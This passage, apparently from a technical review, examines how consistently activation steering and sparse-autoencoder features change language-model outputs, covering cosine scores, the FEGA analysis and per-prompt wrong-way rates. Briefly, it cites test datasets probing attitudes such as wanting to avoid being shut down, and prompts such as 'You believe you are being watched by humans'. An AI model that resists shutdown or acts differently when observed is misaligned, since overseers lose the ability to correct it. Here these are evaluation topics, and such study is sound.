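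Unrelated directions in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, so the floor is a reasonable estimate of the score for unrelated effects. Effects that oppose one another can score below it.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they measure whether a neuron fires at a consistent phase of a brain rhythm. They represent each spike as an arrow of length 1 and take the length of the average arrow, which is $R$ again. *Striatal cholinergic interneuron membrane voltage tracks locomotor rhythms in mice* notes that this measure tends to be too high when there are few spikes. The study excluded neurons with fewer than ten spikes and corrected the remaining scores with the formula for $P$ above. *Movement-related coupling of human subthalamic nucleus spikes to cortical gamma* calls the same correction pairwise phase consistency and notes that it can give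 negative values.

The absolute score has another floor, which adding contexts does not lower. If effects point in random directions, their absolute cosine with any fixed direction averages 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.26 in ten and 0.20 in sixteen. Effect vectors have one entry per vocabulary token, but they may vary mainly within far fewer dimensions, so an absolute score of 0.2 could come from effects that point against the average almost as often as along it.

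### Removing the floor

The simplest remedy is to report the pairwise score, which needs no new measurements. A tester who has the effect vectors can scale them to length 1, add them up and apply the formula.

Alternatively, the tester can compare each effect with an average taken from other contexts, either by leaving out each context in turn or by computing the average on half of the contexts and scoring the other half. Perpendicular effects then correctly score 0. This score also measures how well the average effect seen so far predicts the effect in a new text.

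An average from a handful of contexts is noisy, however, and that lowers the score. Suppose every pair of effects has a cosine of 0.04, whatever the number of contexts:

| Contexts | Cosine to the average of all | Cosine to the average of the others | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

With more contexts, the values in the first two columns converge on 0.20, the square root of 0.04, from opposite sides. Only the pairwise score stays the same, so it is the safest choice for comparing studies that used different numbers of contexts.

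### Measured levels in four models

Duan steered groups of 25 to 32 features per model on fresh Wikipedia text. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest group average. The last column gives the floor for the number of contexts Duan lists, which was 512 for the two smaller models and 256 for the others.

| Model | Absolute | Signed | CV of effect size | $1/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
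| Pythia-70M | 0.80–0.88 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2-small | 0.54–0.61 | 0.54–0.61 | 0.30–0.32 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17–0.21 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.43–0.45 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20–0.22 | — | — | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger SAE | 0.21–0.26 | 0.20–0.26 | — | 0.06 |

The Pythia and GPT-2 scores are far above the floor. Their signed and absolute scores match to three decimal places, so hardly any effects opposed the average. Squaring a cosine gives the share of an effect's squared length that lies along the average direction. By that measure, the average direction accounts for roughly 65% to 77% of a typical effect in Pythia and 29% to 37% in GPT-2. Most of steering's effect on the logits in GPT-2 is therefore specific to the context.

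In Llama, the common direction is weak but probably real. For the larger SAE, signed scores of 0.20 to 0.26 over 256 contexts correspond to pairwise scores of about 0.04 to 0.06, ignoring differences in effect size. For the smaller SAE, Duan gives only absolute scores on fresh text, so we can't tell how many effects pointed against the average.

Gemma's results are much worse than its absolute scores suggest. The signed scores are barely above the floor and correspond to pairwise scores below 0.01. They are lower than the absolute scores because many effects opposed the average. The two scores also rank the feature groups differently. The group that Duan's method predicted would steer cleanly had the lower absolute score (0.17 against 0.21) but the higher signed score (0.10 against 0.08). Duan used the absolute score as the main measure of stability on fresh text.

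These readings assume that Duan steered every feature in all the listed contexts, which the paper does not specify. If each feature was steered in only 48 contexts, as in the original measurements, the floor would be 0.14, and Llama's scores would correspond to pairwise values of about 0.02 to 0.05. Gemma's signed scores would fall below the floor, which would mean that its effects oppose one another more often than unrelated effects do. The larger number of contexts is therefore more plausible for Gemma.

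Duan also does not mention choosing the fresh contexts by how active each feature was. If the choice ignored activity, a typical Gemma feature would be active in only two or three of 256 contexts, and the scores would mostly reflect steering in contexts where the feature is normally inactive. That might explain low consistency, but *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* found little agreement in the same model even where features were active. The study removed each feature in up to 64 contexts and looked for features with a pairwise score of at least 0.80 and effects almost entirely along one line. Across three SAEs, 25 of 10,632 features linked to facts about cities and countries met both criteria. So did 3 of 239 features linked to tasks such as copying and translation.

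Their pairwise threshold of 0.80 is stricter than it may look. With 64 contexts, it corresponds to a mean cosine to the average of about 0.90, which is higher than the best group average in Pythia. The two studies also used slightly different logits. Gemma 2 passes its logits through a soft cap, a function that compresses large values. Duan measured effects after the cap, while *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measured them before it. In a small check, the cap changed individual entries of the effect vectors by as much as 1.44.

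### What a comparison of logits can hide

All of these scores weight every vocabulary entry equally, but a model's prediction usually depends on only a few entries. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example "She poured the milk into the ___", where both "cup" and "glass" are likely. A small change in the difference between those two logits can reverse the prediction, while a much larger change among the logits of implausible tokens has almost no effect.

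KL divergence takes this into account. If $\delta_t$ is the change in token $t$'s logit and $p_t$ is the token's original probability, then for small changes

$$D \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t\,(\delta_t - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_t p_t\,\delta_t$$

The divergence is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives the same approximation for steering vectors. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half, raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.005. Making the same change to two tokens with almost no probability gives a divergence of almost zero, although the effect vector has the same length.

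The difference can be large. Xu edited the final hidden state of ten models, including Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, along the directions that move the logits least. These edits moved the logits less than random edits of the same length, but on average they changed the predictions several times as much. Xu tested only the last step before the logits, so it is unknown how large the difference is for steering at earlier layers.

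A feature can have a consistent effect on the prediction and still get a very low consistency score. Suppose steering always raises the logit of "glass" by 1 and lowers that of "cup" by 1, but also moves the logits of 50,000 implausible tokens up or down by 0.1 at random in each context. The odds of "glass" over "cup" rise more than sevenfold in every context. But the consistent part of each effect vector has a squared length of 2 and the random part has a squared length of 500, so the expected pairwise score is 2/502, or about 0.004.

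The score can also be too high, because a uniform shift of all the logits adds a shared component to every effect vector without changing the prediction. With 50,000 tokens, a shift of 0.009 per logit has a length of about 2. If the remaining parts of the effects each have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the pairwise score is 0.80. Subtracting the mean change from each effect vector before computing cosines removes the shared component. Duan's definition omits this step, so a common shift could account for part of the measured agreement, unless the software had already centred the logits.

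Weighting tokens by probability would make the cosines reflect the prediction more closely. But the weights differ between contexts, so a tester would have to choose a common set, such as the average probabilities over all contexts. A tester could also look only at tokens that matter for the intended behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) records the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour, with and without steering. This requires knowing that answer in advance, which is often impossible for an SAE feature with a doubtful label.

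Identical effect vectors can change the output probabilities by very different amounts. As *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) points out, the difference between two logits does not determine their probabilities, which also depend on all the other logits. If steering adds 3 to the logit for "Paris" and nothing to the others, a probability of 1% becomes 17%, and a probability of 50% becomes 95%, but a probability of 99% rises by less than one percentage point. The effect on the logits is the same each time, but someone reading the output would see a large change in some texts and none in others.

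Finally, both studies measure the effect on a single next token. A politeness feature might make "Certainly" more likely after one request and "Unfortunately" more likely after another. The two effect vectors could be nearly perpendicular even though both replies become more polite. Conversely, steering might favour the same opening word in every context but produce replies that differ in tone and content.

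## Finding out how effects vary when they do not agree

A low consistency score shows that a feature's effects disagree but not how they disagree, which matters for steering with the feature. For example, effects that reverse in some contexts require a different response from effects that scatter at random. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), a procedure for identifying the pattern of disagreement.

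### From effects to a similarity matrix

FEGA starts with the effects of removing one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active, measured against the SAE's full reconstruction. It needs at least eight usable contexts because a few effects can look orderly by chance. For example, any three vectors fit within three dimensions.

The next step scales every effect to length 1, which gives $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and puts the cosine similarity of each pair into a matrix with one row and one column per context:

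$$K_{ik} = v_i \cdot v_k$$

The average of the entries off the diagonal is the pairwise score. The full matrix also shows which contexts agree with which.

Gemma 2 2B, the model in this study, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so storing every effect vector would be expensive. FEGA stores the change $\delta$ in the much shorter vector that the model multiplies by its unembedding matrix $W_U$. Because $\Delta\ell = W_U\delta$, the dot product of two effects is

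$$\Delta\ell_i \cdot \Delta\ell_k = \delta_i^\top (W_U^\top W_U)\, \delta_k$$

A tester can compute the matrix in brackets once and reuse it for every pair.

The eigenvalues of $K$, written $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$, measure how the effects spread over a set of perpendicular directions called components. The first component is the line that captures as much of the effects' squared length as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Every effect has length 1, so the eigenvalues add up to $n$. Two summaries follow from them, the share of squared length in the first $k$ components and the effective rank:

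$$S_k = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{n}, \qquad r = \frac{n^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the effects spread evenly over $k$ components, the effective rank is exactly $k$. Here are both summaries for five invented features, each with 12 effects:

| Pattern | Pairwise score | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $S_3$ | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight effects point one way, four the opposite way | 0.03 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
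| Three perpendicular groups of four | 0.27 | 33% | 67% | 100% | 3.0 |
| Spread evenly around a circle | −0.09 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| A shared direction plus smaller deviations around a circle | 0.73 | 75% | 88% | 100% | 1.7 |
| All perpendicular to one another | 0.00 | 8% | 17% | 25% | 12.0 |

The pairwise score is nearly the same for the feature with opposite effects (0.03) and the one with unrelated effects (0.00), but the effective rank is 1 for the first and 12 for the second.

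### Five tests, from specific to general

FEGA tries five patterns in a fixed order and keeps the first that fits. The order matters because effects that share a single direction also lie in a plane.

A feature's effects count as having **one direction** if the pairwise score is at least 0.80. Adding a constant amount of such a feature changes the logits in much the same direction in every context, though the size of the change may vary.

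**One axis with two signs.** If a single component captures at least 80% of the squared length but the pairwise score is low, some effects may oppose the others. FEGA projects each effect onto the first component, $s_i = v_i \cdot u_1$, and calculates the proportion on the less common side:

$$B = \frac{\min(\text{number with } s_i > 0,\ \text{number with } s_i < 0)}{n}$$

The feature qualifies if $B$ is at least 0.15. In the example with eight effects against four, $B$ is 0.33. Removal always pushes the activation in the same direction, so the later layers must cause the reversal. To use such a feature, someone would have to find out which contexts reverse its effect, then reverse the push in those contexts. Comparing Duan's absolute and signed scores gives a rough version of this test. Both scores were low for Gemma, so reversals alone can't explain the disagreement in that model.

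To check whether the effects fall into several distinct directions, FEGA fits between one and four clusters to them, using a statistical criterion that penalises extra clusters. It accepts more than one cluster only if each holds at least 10% of the weight and has an internal pairwise score of at least 0.70. The internal scores must also exceed the overall pairwise score by at least 0.10 on average, and the clusters must reappear when FEGA refits them on subsets of the contexts.

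For such a feature, a fixed push would have several different effects depending on the context, so a natural remedy is to choose the push according to the input. *IDEEA* (2026) clusters activations and applies the nearest cluster's steering direction. *Curveball Steering* (2026) provides some support for this approach, having found that steering vectors computed separately for each cluster of activations differed substantially from the single vector computed for all of them. But both methods cluster activations, whereas FEGA clusters effects, and the two groupings may not match.

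To test whether the effects lie in a low-dimensional space, FEGA looks for the smallest number of components, out of 2, 3, 4 and 8, that captures at least 90% of the squared length. It also requires a minimum effective rank, a meaningful share for the last component counted, and a clear drop after that component, because effects that lie mostly along one line can also meet the 90% threshold. For example, if the components hold 91%, 8% and 1%, the first two capture 99%, but the effective rank is only 1.2. With shares of 50%, 45%, 3% and 2%, the second component matters and the effective rank is 2.2.

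Steering such a feature may change several related sets of words, in proportions that depend on the context. A tester can identify these sets by listing the tokens that each component raises and lowers. The feature may also be part of a larger structure. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* argues that no single SAE feature captures a whole curved structure, though a group of features can reconstruct it. If the feature belongs to such a group, the group is a better unit to steer and score.

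**Variation around an average.** Some features have a dependable average effect plus smaller deviations that follow a pattern. FEGA subtracts the average of the scaled effects and examines the remainder, whose share of the squared length is $1 - R^2$, where $R$ is the length of that average. This category requires that at least 10% remain and that two, three or four components capture at least 80% of the remainder. In the table's fourth example, 25% remains and two components capture all of it. A constant push would be usable there if the deviations are harmless in the contexts that matter.

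When none of these patterns fits, FEGA checks for a partial match. It classifies the effects as diffuse if they spread over many components, and otherwise leaves the feature's geometry undefined.

### What FEGA found in Gemma 2 2B

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* applied FEGA to three SAEs (a ReLU, a TopK and a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE) trained on the output of layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. It used five tasks to choose features.

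Four of the tasks depend on instructions or examples in the prompt. In one, a random sequence of words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. Another assigns labels to random trigger words, so that a list containing "smell" and "produce" should get the answer "find". A third is rule completion with invented words, as in "Every storpist is a stopin". The fourth is translation, which also draws on vocabulary the model learned in training. For these tasks the study selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples the model answered correctly, both overall and within each of at least 90% of the prompt templates.

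In the fifth task, the model must name the country a city is in. The prompts come from RAVEL, a dataset for testing whether an intervention can change one fact about something without changing others. An optimisation procedure selected small sets of features that could make the model answer "Japan" to a question about Paris while leaving other facts unchanged, such as the city's language. It chose 19,382 features across the three SAEs, of which 10,632 had enough usable contexts for FEGA.

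| Pattern of effects | Prompt-based tasks, all SAEs | Country, ReLU | Country, TopK | Country, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One axis, two signs | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Several directions | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Low-dimensional, including around an average | 3 | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
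| **Total** | **239** | **7,715** | **1,167** | **1,750** |

The 239 in the second column includes some features more than once because they were selected for several tasks. For example, four of the five TopK features for copying were also among the nine for the trigger-word task. Translation accounts for 57 of the 239.

Single directions, opposite signs and distinct clusters were all rare in every group. The last two together describe only 26 of the 10,632 country features. Reversing the push in some contexts, or choosing between a few directions, would therefore seldom help with features like these.

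The percentages make the low-dimensional results look more secure than they are. Suppose a feature has exactly eight usable contexts and its effects are all perpendicular to one another. Eight components capture everything, the effective rank is 8 and no ninth component follows, so the feature passes every published threshold for an eight-dimensional space even though its effects have nothing in common. About two-thirds of the country features in the low-dimensional row have spaces of three, four or eight dimensions, and the published counts combine those sizes without showing how many contexts each feature had. Some of these features may therefore have unrelated effects. FEGA rechecks its labels on subsets of the contexts, but a failed check only lowers the label's confidence, so the feature stays in the count.

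The thresholds can also exclude useful features. A feature with a pairwise score of 0.75 would be consistent enough for many purposes, but FEGA would not count it as having a single direction. "Undefined" is the largest category in every column of the table, and it means only that the effects met none of the criteria, so it is weaker evidence of scatter than "diffuse".

All of these results come from one layer of one model, and the effects were measured at the output, 13 blocks later. A feature's effects could remain orderly for several layers and scatter only near the end. Running FEGA at successive layers would show where they scatter.

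### Values and pointers

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* explains how features differ by comparing them to variables in programming, which can hold either a value or a pointer to where a value is stored. A value-like feature carries fixed information. A feature for Paris, for example, might have the same effect whether the text is about capitals or holidays. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt. A copying feature would help produce "apple" in one text and "car" in another, so its effects on the logits would have to differ.

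Even a value-like feature may have varied effects. Removing a feature for France could raise the probability of rival countries' names in one sentence and change the probability of language names in another. However, the study predicts more limited variation for value-like features, and cites the greater share of low-dimensional effects among the country features as support.

The support is weaker than it looks. If value-like features had more uniform effects, single directions should be more common among them, but they were rarer, at 0.2% against 1.3% for the prompt-based tasks. The 1.3% represents only three cases, though, which is too few to establish a difference in the other direction. The gap in low-dimensional structure could partly reflect the number of contexts, because a small number of effects fits more easily into a few dimensions. Features that are active in at least 90% of a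 task's examples would normally supply all 64 contexts. Many country features were active in far fewer contexts, since nearly half of those selected lacked enough evidence for FEGA to continue.

It is also unclear whether each of the 239 features performs an operation, because the study selected them for being active. To test their role, it removed all the features selected for a task at once. Removing the nine TopK features for the trigger-word task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the five ReLU features for copying had a much smaller effect, reducing accuracy to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the comparison sets.

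Such results show that the groups matter, but FEGA removes one feature at a time. The other features may then carry the same information and keep the operation running. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind chatbot personas, reports a preliminary check in which removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to affect. The study used steering instead, because adding a signal works even when several features share a role. Some of the scatter among the pointer-like features may therefore be minor side effects of removing one feature while the rest of its group still performs the operation.

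### One job, many outputs

Experiments that score a feature's job directly give better evidence that one feature can do the same job with different outputs. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) started with prompts that teach a task by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small". Averaging the model's activations at the arrows gives a vector that makes the model perform the task without examples. They broke these vectors down into SAE features, steered Gemma 1 2B with one feature at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answers on every task.

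Most of the features helped with exactly one task, and the exceptions were mainly among related tasks, such as translations into English. Kharlapenko and colleagues clipped their scores, which could hide harm to other tasks. A feature that helps with antonyms has to make "cold" more likely after "hot" and "small" more likely after "big", so its effects differ between contexts even though its function stays the same.

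How badly a direction-based score treats such a feature depends on what else the feature does. Suppose that steering raises the correct antonym's logit by 3 and also has an effect of length 1 that is the same everywhere, perhaps a general preference for adjectives. If the shared effect is perpendicular to the rest, two contexts with different answers have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{1^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.1$$

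If steering raised the correct answer by only 1, the cosine similarity would be 0.5. The score would rise because steering the feature had less of its intended effect.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that a fixed direction can perform an operation reliably. The study tested vectors for 12 tasks in six models. Each vector was the average activation with examples minus the average activation without them. Depending on the model, adding the vector for plurals gave the right answer in 84.5% to 100% of cases, and adding the one for past tenses did so in 82% to 98%. The vectors did not point towards the answers. When Nadaf multiplied them by the unembedding matrix, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments such as "aber" and "oman", and on average no more than 3.5% of the top 50 were correct answers for the task. The later layers evidently combined the vector with the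 input word to produce the answer.

Unlike single SAE features, these vectors are averages over many activations. Nadaf reported results at the best layer and strength for each vector. The results show that an operation can have a fixed direction inside the model and varied effects on the output, but they don't show how many SAE features behave this way.

### Scoring the function instead of the direction

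To test whether a feature has a consistent function, a researcher has to predict the intervention's effect on each prompt. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, did this for whole activation vectors. In one example, the first prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model has to say what Tim loves. A second prompt pairs the people and items differently, with Ann and pie in second place, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first.

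The model's new answer depends on what the copied activation refers to:

- If it refers to the second position in the list, the answer should be "jam".
- If it refers to Ann, the answer should be "ale".
- If it refers directly to the item pie, the answer should be "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found evidence of all three kinds of reference. In lists of 20 pairs, position dominated near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. A model that combined all three kinds predicted the next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) used similar swaps to separate the "address" that a model uses to find a piece of information from the information it retrieves. In both studies, a stated rule predicted how the outputs varied from prompt to prompt.

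In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the information needed for this kind of retrieval reached the last token at layers 16 to 18. FEGA examined layer 12, so the pointer-like features it found may serve an earlier step, such as identifying the task, and may not point to the answer. The two studies used different prompts and different versions of the model, so we can't tell from them whether this is the case.

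A tester could adapt the approach to a single feature by grouping tokens by role. For an antonym feature, the roles might be the correct antonym, the input word and everything else. If steering raises the correct antonym's score by 2 in every context and changes nothing else, its effects are identical by role, even though effects on different antonyms are perpendicular in the full vocabulary. It is easy to invent a rule afterwards that makes scattered effects look purposeful, so the tester needs to fix the roles before looking at the effects and then check them on new prompts. Comparing the feature with others that are active equally often would also help.

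This distinction affects how to steer. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* suggests that fixed vectors may be insufficient for controlling copying and similar operations, because their effects change with the prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) instead uses a trained adapter whose push depends on both the prompt and the target concept. But effects that vary across prompts do not by themselves show that the push needs to vary. A fixed vector can make the model give plurals precisely because its effects on the logits change with the input word, though the same variation makes it unsuitable for making one particular word more likely everywhere.

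## Testing consistency on whole prompts and behaviours

An effect vector covers the whole vocabulary at a single token, but most people who steer a model care about a behaviour, such as whether the model flatters the user. To measure consistency for a behaviour, a tester chooses a way to score it and checks whether steering moves the score in the intended direction on every prompt.

### A slope for each prompt

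Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced a measure of this kind. Their prompts are multiple-choice questions in which one answer matches the behaviour and the other opposes it. The score for prompt $i$ is the difference between the two answers' logits:

$$m_i(\alpha) = \ell_{\text{match}} - \ell_{\text{oppose}}$$

They steer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line to the seven scores. The slope of that line is the steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope is

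$$s_i = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, m_i(\alpha_k)}{\sum_k \alpha_k^2}$$

A slope of 1 means that each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the matching answer over the opposing one by about 2.7.

One can also fit the line to a dataset's average scores. The formula is linear in the scores, so this gives the average of the individual slopes, which can hide a great deal. Here are three invented behaviours, each with ten prompts:

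| Slopes | Average | Median | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten between 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Six at 2.5, four at −1.25 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Two at 5, eight at 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |

If the second behaviour were politeness, steering towards it would make the model ruder on four prompts out of ten.

These slopes measure something narrower than the cosine scores do. The change in $m_i$ is the difference between two entries of the effect vector, so changes to other tokens don't affect it. The feature that always favoured "glass" over "cup" had a pairwise score of about 0.004, yet its slope for that choice would be positive in every context. Cosine scores can also be high while the slopes are inconsistent, if the effect vectors agree almost everywhere except in the two entries being compared.

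The model's answer can stay the same even when the slope is positive. If a prompt starts at $m = -6$ and has a slope of 1, its score is still −4.5 at the highest strength, and the model still prefers the opposing answer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) instead averages the probability of the matching answer. Probabilities are closer to what a user would notice, but they barely change on prompts where the model already strongly prefers one answer, as in the earlier "Paris" example.

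### How often steering goes the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, most of which contain model-written questions about personality, politics, ethics and attitudes such as wanting to avoid being shut down. For each dataset, they built a steering vector by contrasting the activations at answers that matched the target behaviour with those at answers that opposed it. They then used the vector to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on held-out questions.

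Slopes varied widely within every dataset and included negative values. In several datasets, almost half of the prompts moved the wrong way, which is about what a random direction would produce. For small pushes, reversing a direction reverses the sign of every slope, so the wrong-way share averages 50% over all possible directions.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 36 datasets with the same Llama model. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% across individual datasets.

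Braun and colleagues compared a strength of 1 with no steering instead of fitting a slope. The two methods can disagree. Suppose a prompt's scores at the seven strengths are −3, −2, −1, 0, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. The slope is +0.86, but steering forwards at a strength of 1 lowers the score by 0.3. Someone who will only steer forwards should look at the positive strengths separately.

Part of the spread comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that the matching answer was equally often A and B. In many datasets, steering still worked better when the matching answer was a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" and not "No". Suppose the slope is 2 when the matching answer is A and −1 when it is B. The average, 0.5, reflects the behaviour, and a push towards the letter A adds 1.5 in the first case and subtracts 1.5 in the second. A tester can cancel the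 letter effect by asking each question twice, with the matching answer as A and then as B, and averaging the two slopes. The benefit would vary by dataset, because answer format explained much of the variance in some and little in others.

### Changing the prompt

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Across datasets, average slopes with and without these instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen.

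The correlations show that the datasets kept roughly the same order, but they don't measure whether steering worked as well as before. They would be 1 even if every slope had halved. On average, steering became less effective, particularly in Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the instruction had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, though this relationship was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This relationship matters because people often steer to get behaviour that the model would not otherwise show. All of these correlations use dataset averages, so they don't show whether steering failed on the same prompts before and after the change.

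Raj steered four models on seven behaviours and found that average gains on the multiple-choice questions used to choose the settings closely tracked gains on new questions from the same datasets (rank correlation 0.945). In a harder test, Raj steered sycophancy, refusal and hallucination in free text, and the effects carried over unevenly. Wrong-way shares from multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to a model's ordinary replies.

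### Why one direction may not be enough

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun's longer study of the 36 datasets, tries to explain the unreliability by examining the activations used to compute each steering vector. Each training question gives one difference vector, the activation at the matching answer minus the activation at the opposing one. The steering vector is the average of these difference vectors.

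Braun examined two properties. Directional agreement is the mean cosine similarity between the differences and their average. This is the same calculation as the signed consistency score, but applied to activations instead of effects. Separability is the distance between the matching and opposing activations along the steering direction, relative to their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

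Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each set. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the sets barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, $d'$ is 1. If the distributions are also bell-shaped, about 31% of each set then lies closer to the other set's mean.

Datasets that scored higher on either property had larger average effects and fewer wrong-way prompts, and the rank correlations were statistically significant. The steering vector is the average of the differences, so it is shorter when they disagree and partly cancel. On average, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. Weighted by length, the mean cosine similarity between the differences and the steering vector was therefore about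 0.5 in the first group and less than 0.25 in the second. In the six most steerable datasets, 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts moved the wrong way, depending on how Braun built the vector, compared with about half in the six least steerable.

Steering adds the same vector to every text, so it cannot work for texts that need opposite changes. Suppose the matching answer lies 2 units to the right of the opposing one in two-thirds of texts, and 1 unit to the left in the rest. The average difference is 1 unit to the right. Steering in that direction moves the other third away from the matching answer, and stronger steering moves them further. Braun concludes that some behaviours need a more flexible intervention than adding a constant vector.

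The evidence is correlational, as Braun acknowledges, and some results complicate the explanation. Braun built vectors in seven ways, using different combinations of instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Adding instructions or examples made the differences agree more but did not make steering more reliable, so high agreement does not guarantee reliable steering. One possible reason is that the same instruction adds a similar shift to every difference, whatever the question.

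The seven methods also produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Between 29% and 43% of prompts moved the wrong way, depending on the method. Datasets that were easy to steer with one type of vector were usually easy to steer with the others, but the effects on individual prompts varied much more between methods and were negatively correlated for some pairs. A prompt that one vector steers the wrong way may respond correctly to another, so a tester who replaces a vector needs to repeat the test.

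Braun also trained classifiers that separated the matching and opposing activations with little overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because each classifier had only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are arbitrary.

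### Other models and tasks

Braun's results come from one model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in *Steering off Course*. Two of the methods are meant to make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, without examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units within an attention module), and it is added to the residual stream. A task vector is an activation from a prompt that contains examples, and it replaces the residual stream at one layer.

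On 11 tasks, Da Silva and colleagues compared each model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table gives the share of model–task pairs in which steering reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | Half | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 52% | 28% |
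| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each pair. Even so, tuned function vectors reached less than half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of cases. Tuning the strength and the number of attention heads made a large difference, so a poor result at one setting does not show that a method can't work in that model.

Da Silva and colleagues found no clear architectural reason for the differences between models. Further training for chat improved average results for function vectors but worsened them for task vectors. Nadaf's vectors for plurals worked well in all six models tested, but anyone who wants to use a similar vector in another model still needs to test it there.

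The third method, DoLa, adjusts the model's predictions by comparing its final layer with an earlier one, without adding a vector. It clearly improved factual accuracy in the first Llama model but made little or no improvement in most of the other models.

These are average accuracies, so they show how efficacy varies across models and tasks but not how many prompts move the wrong way.

### What carries over to SAE features

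Most of this evidence concerns vectors built from contrasting examples, but slopes arise in the same way for SAE features. Applying the earlier local approximation to the behaviour score gives

$$s_i \approx \nabla m_i(h_i) \cdot d_f$$

for small pushes. The score moves the wrong way when $d_f$ points against the gradient $\nabla m_i$, whether $d_f$ came from an SAE or from contrasting examples. The slope and the wrong-way share are therefore suitable measures for both.

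The percentages for contrastive vectors do not carry over to SAE directions. Researchers build a contrastive vector to raise a stated behaviour, and it may pick up the answer letters in its training questions. An SAE direction has no target behaviour. It is also not computed from matched differences, so Braun's agreement score has no direct equivalent for it. The tester has to take the target from the feature's label, which may be wrong, or choose the feature by its effect on the output, as *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) proposes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* found scattered effects in Gemma, but these cover the whole vocabulary rather than a chosen behaviour, so they do not show how often features steer the wrong way.

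Evidence from several prompts exists for a few SAE features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature on eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 replies to each question at each strength:

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

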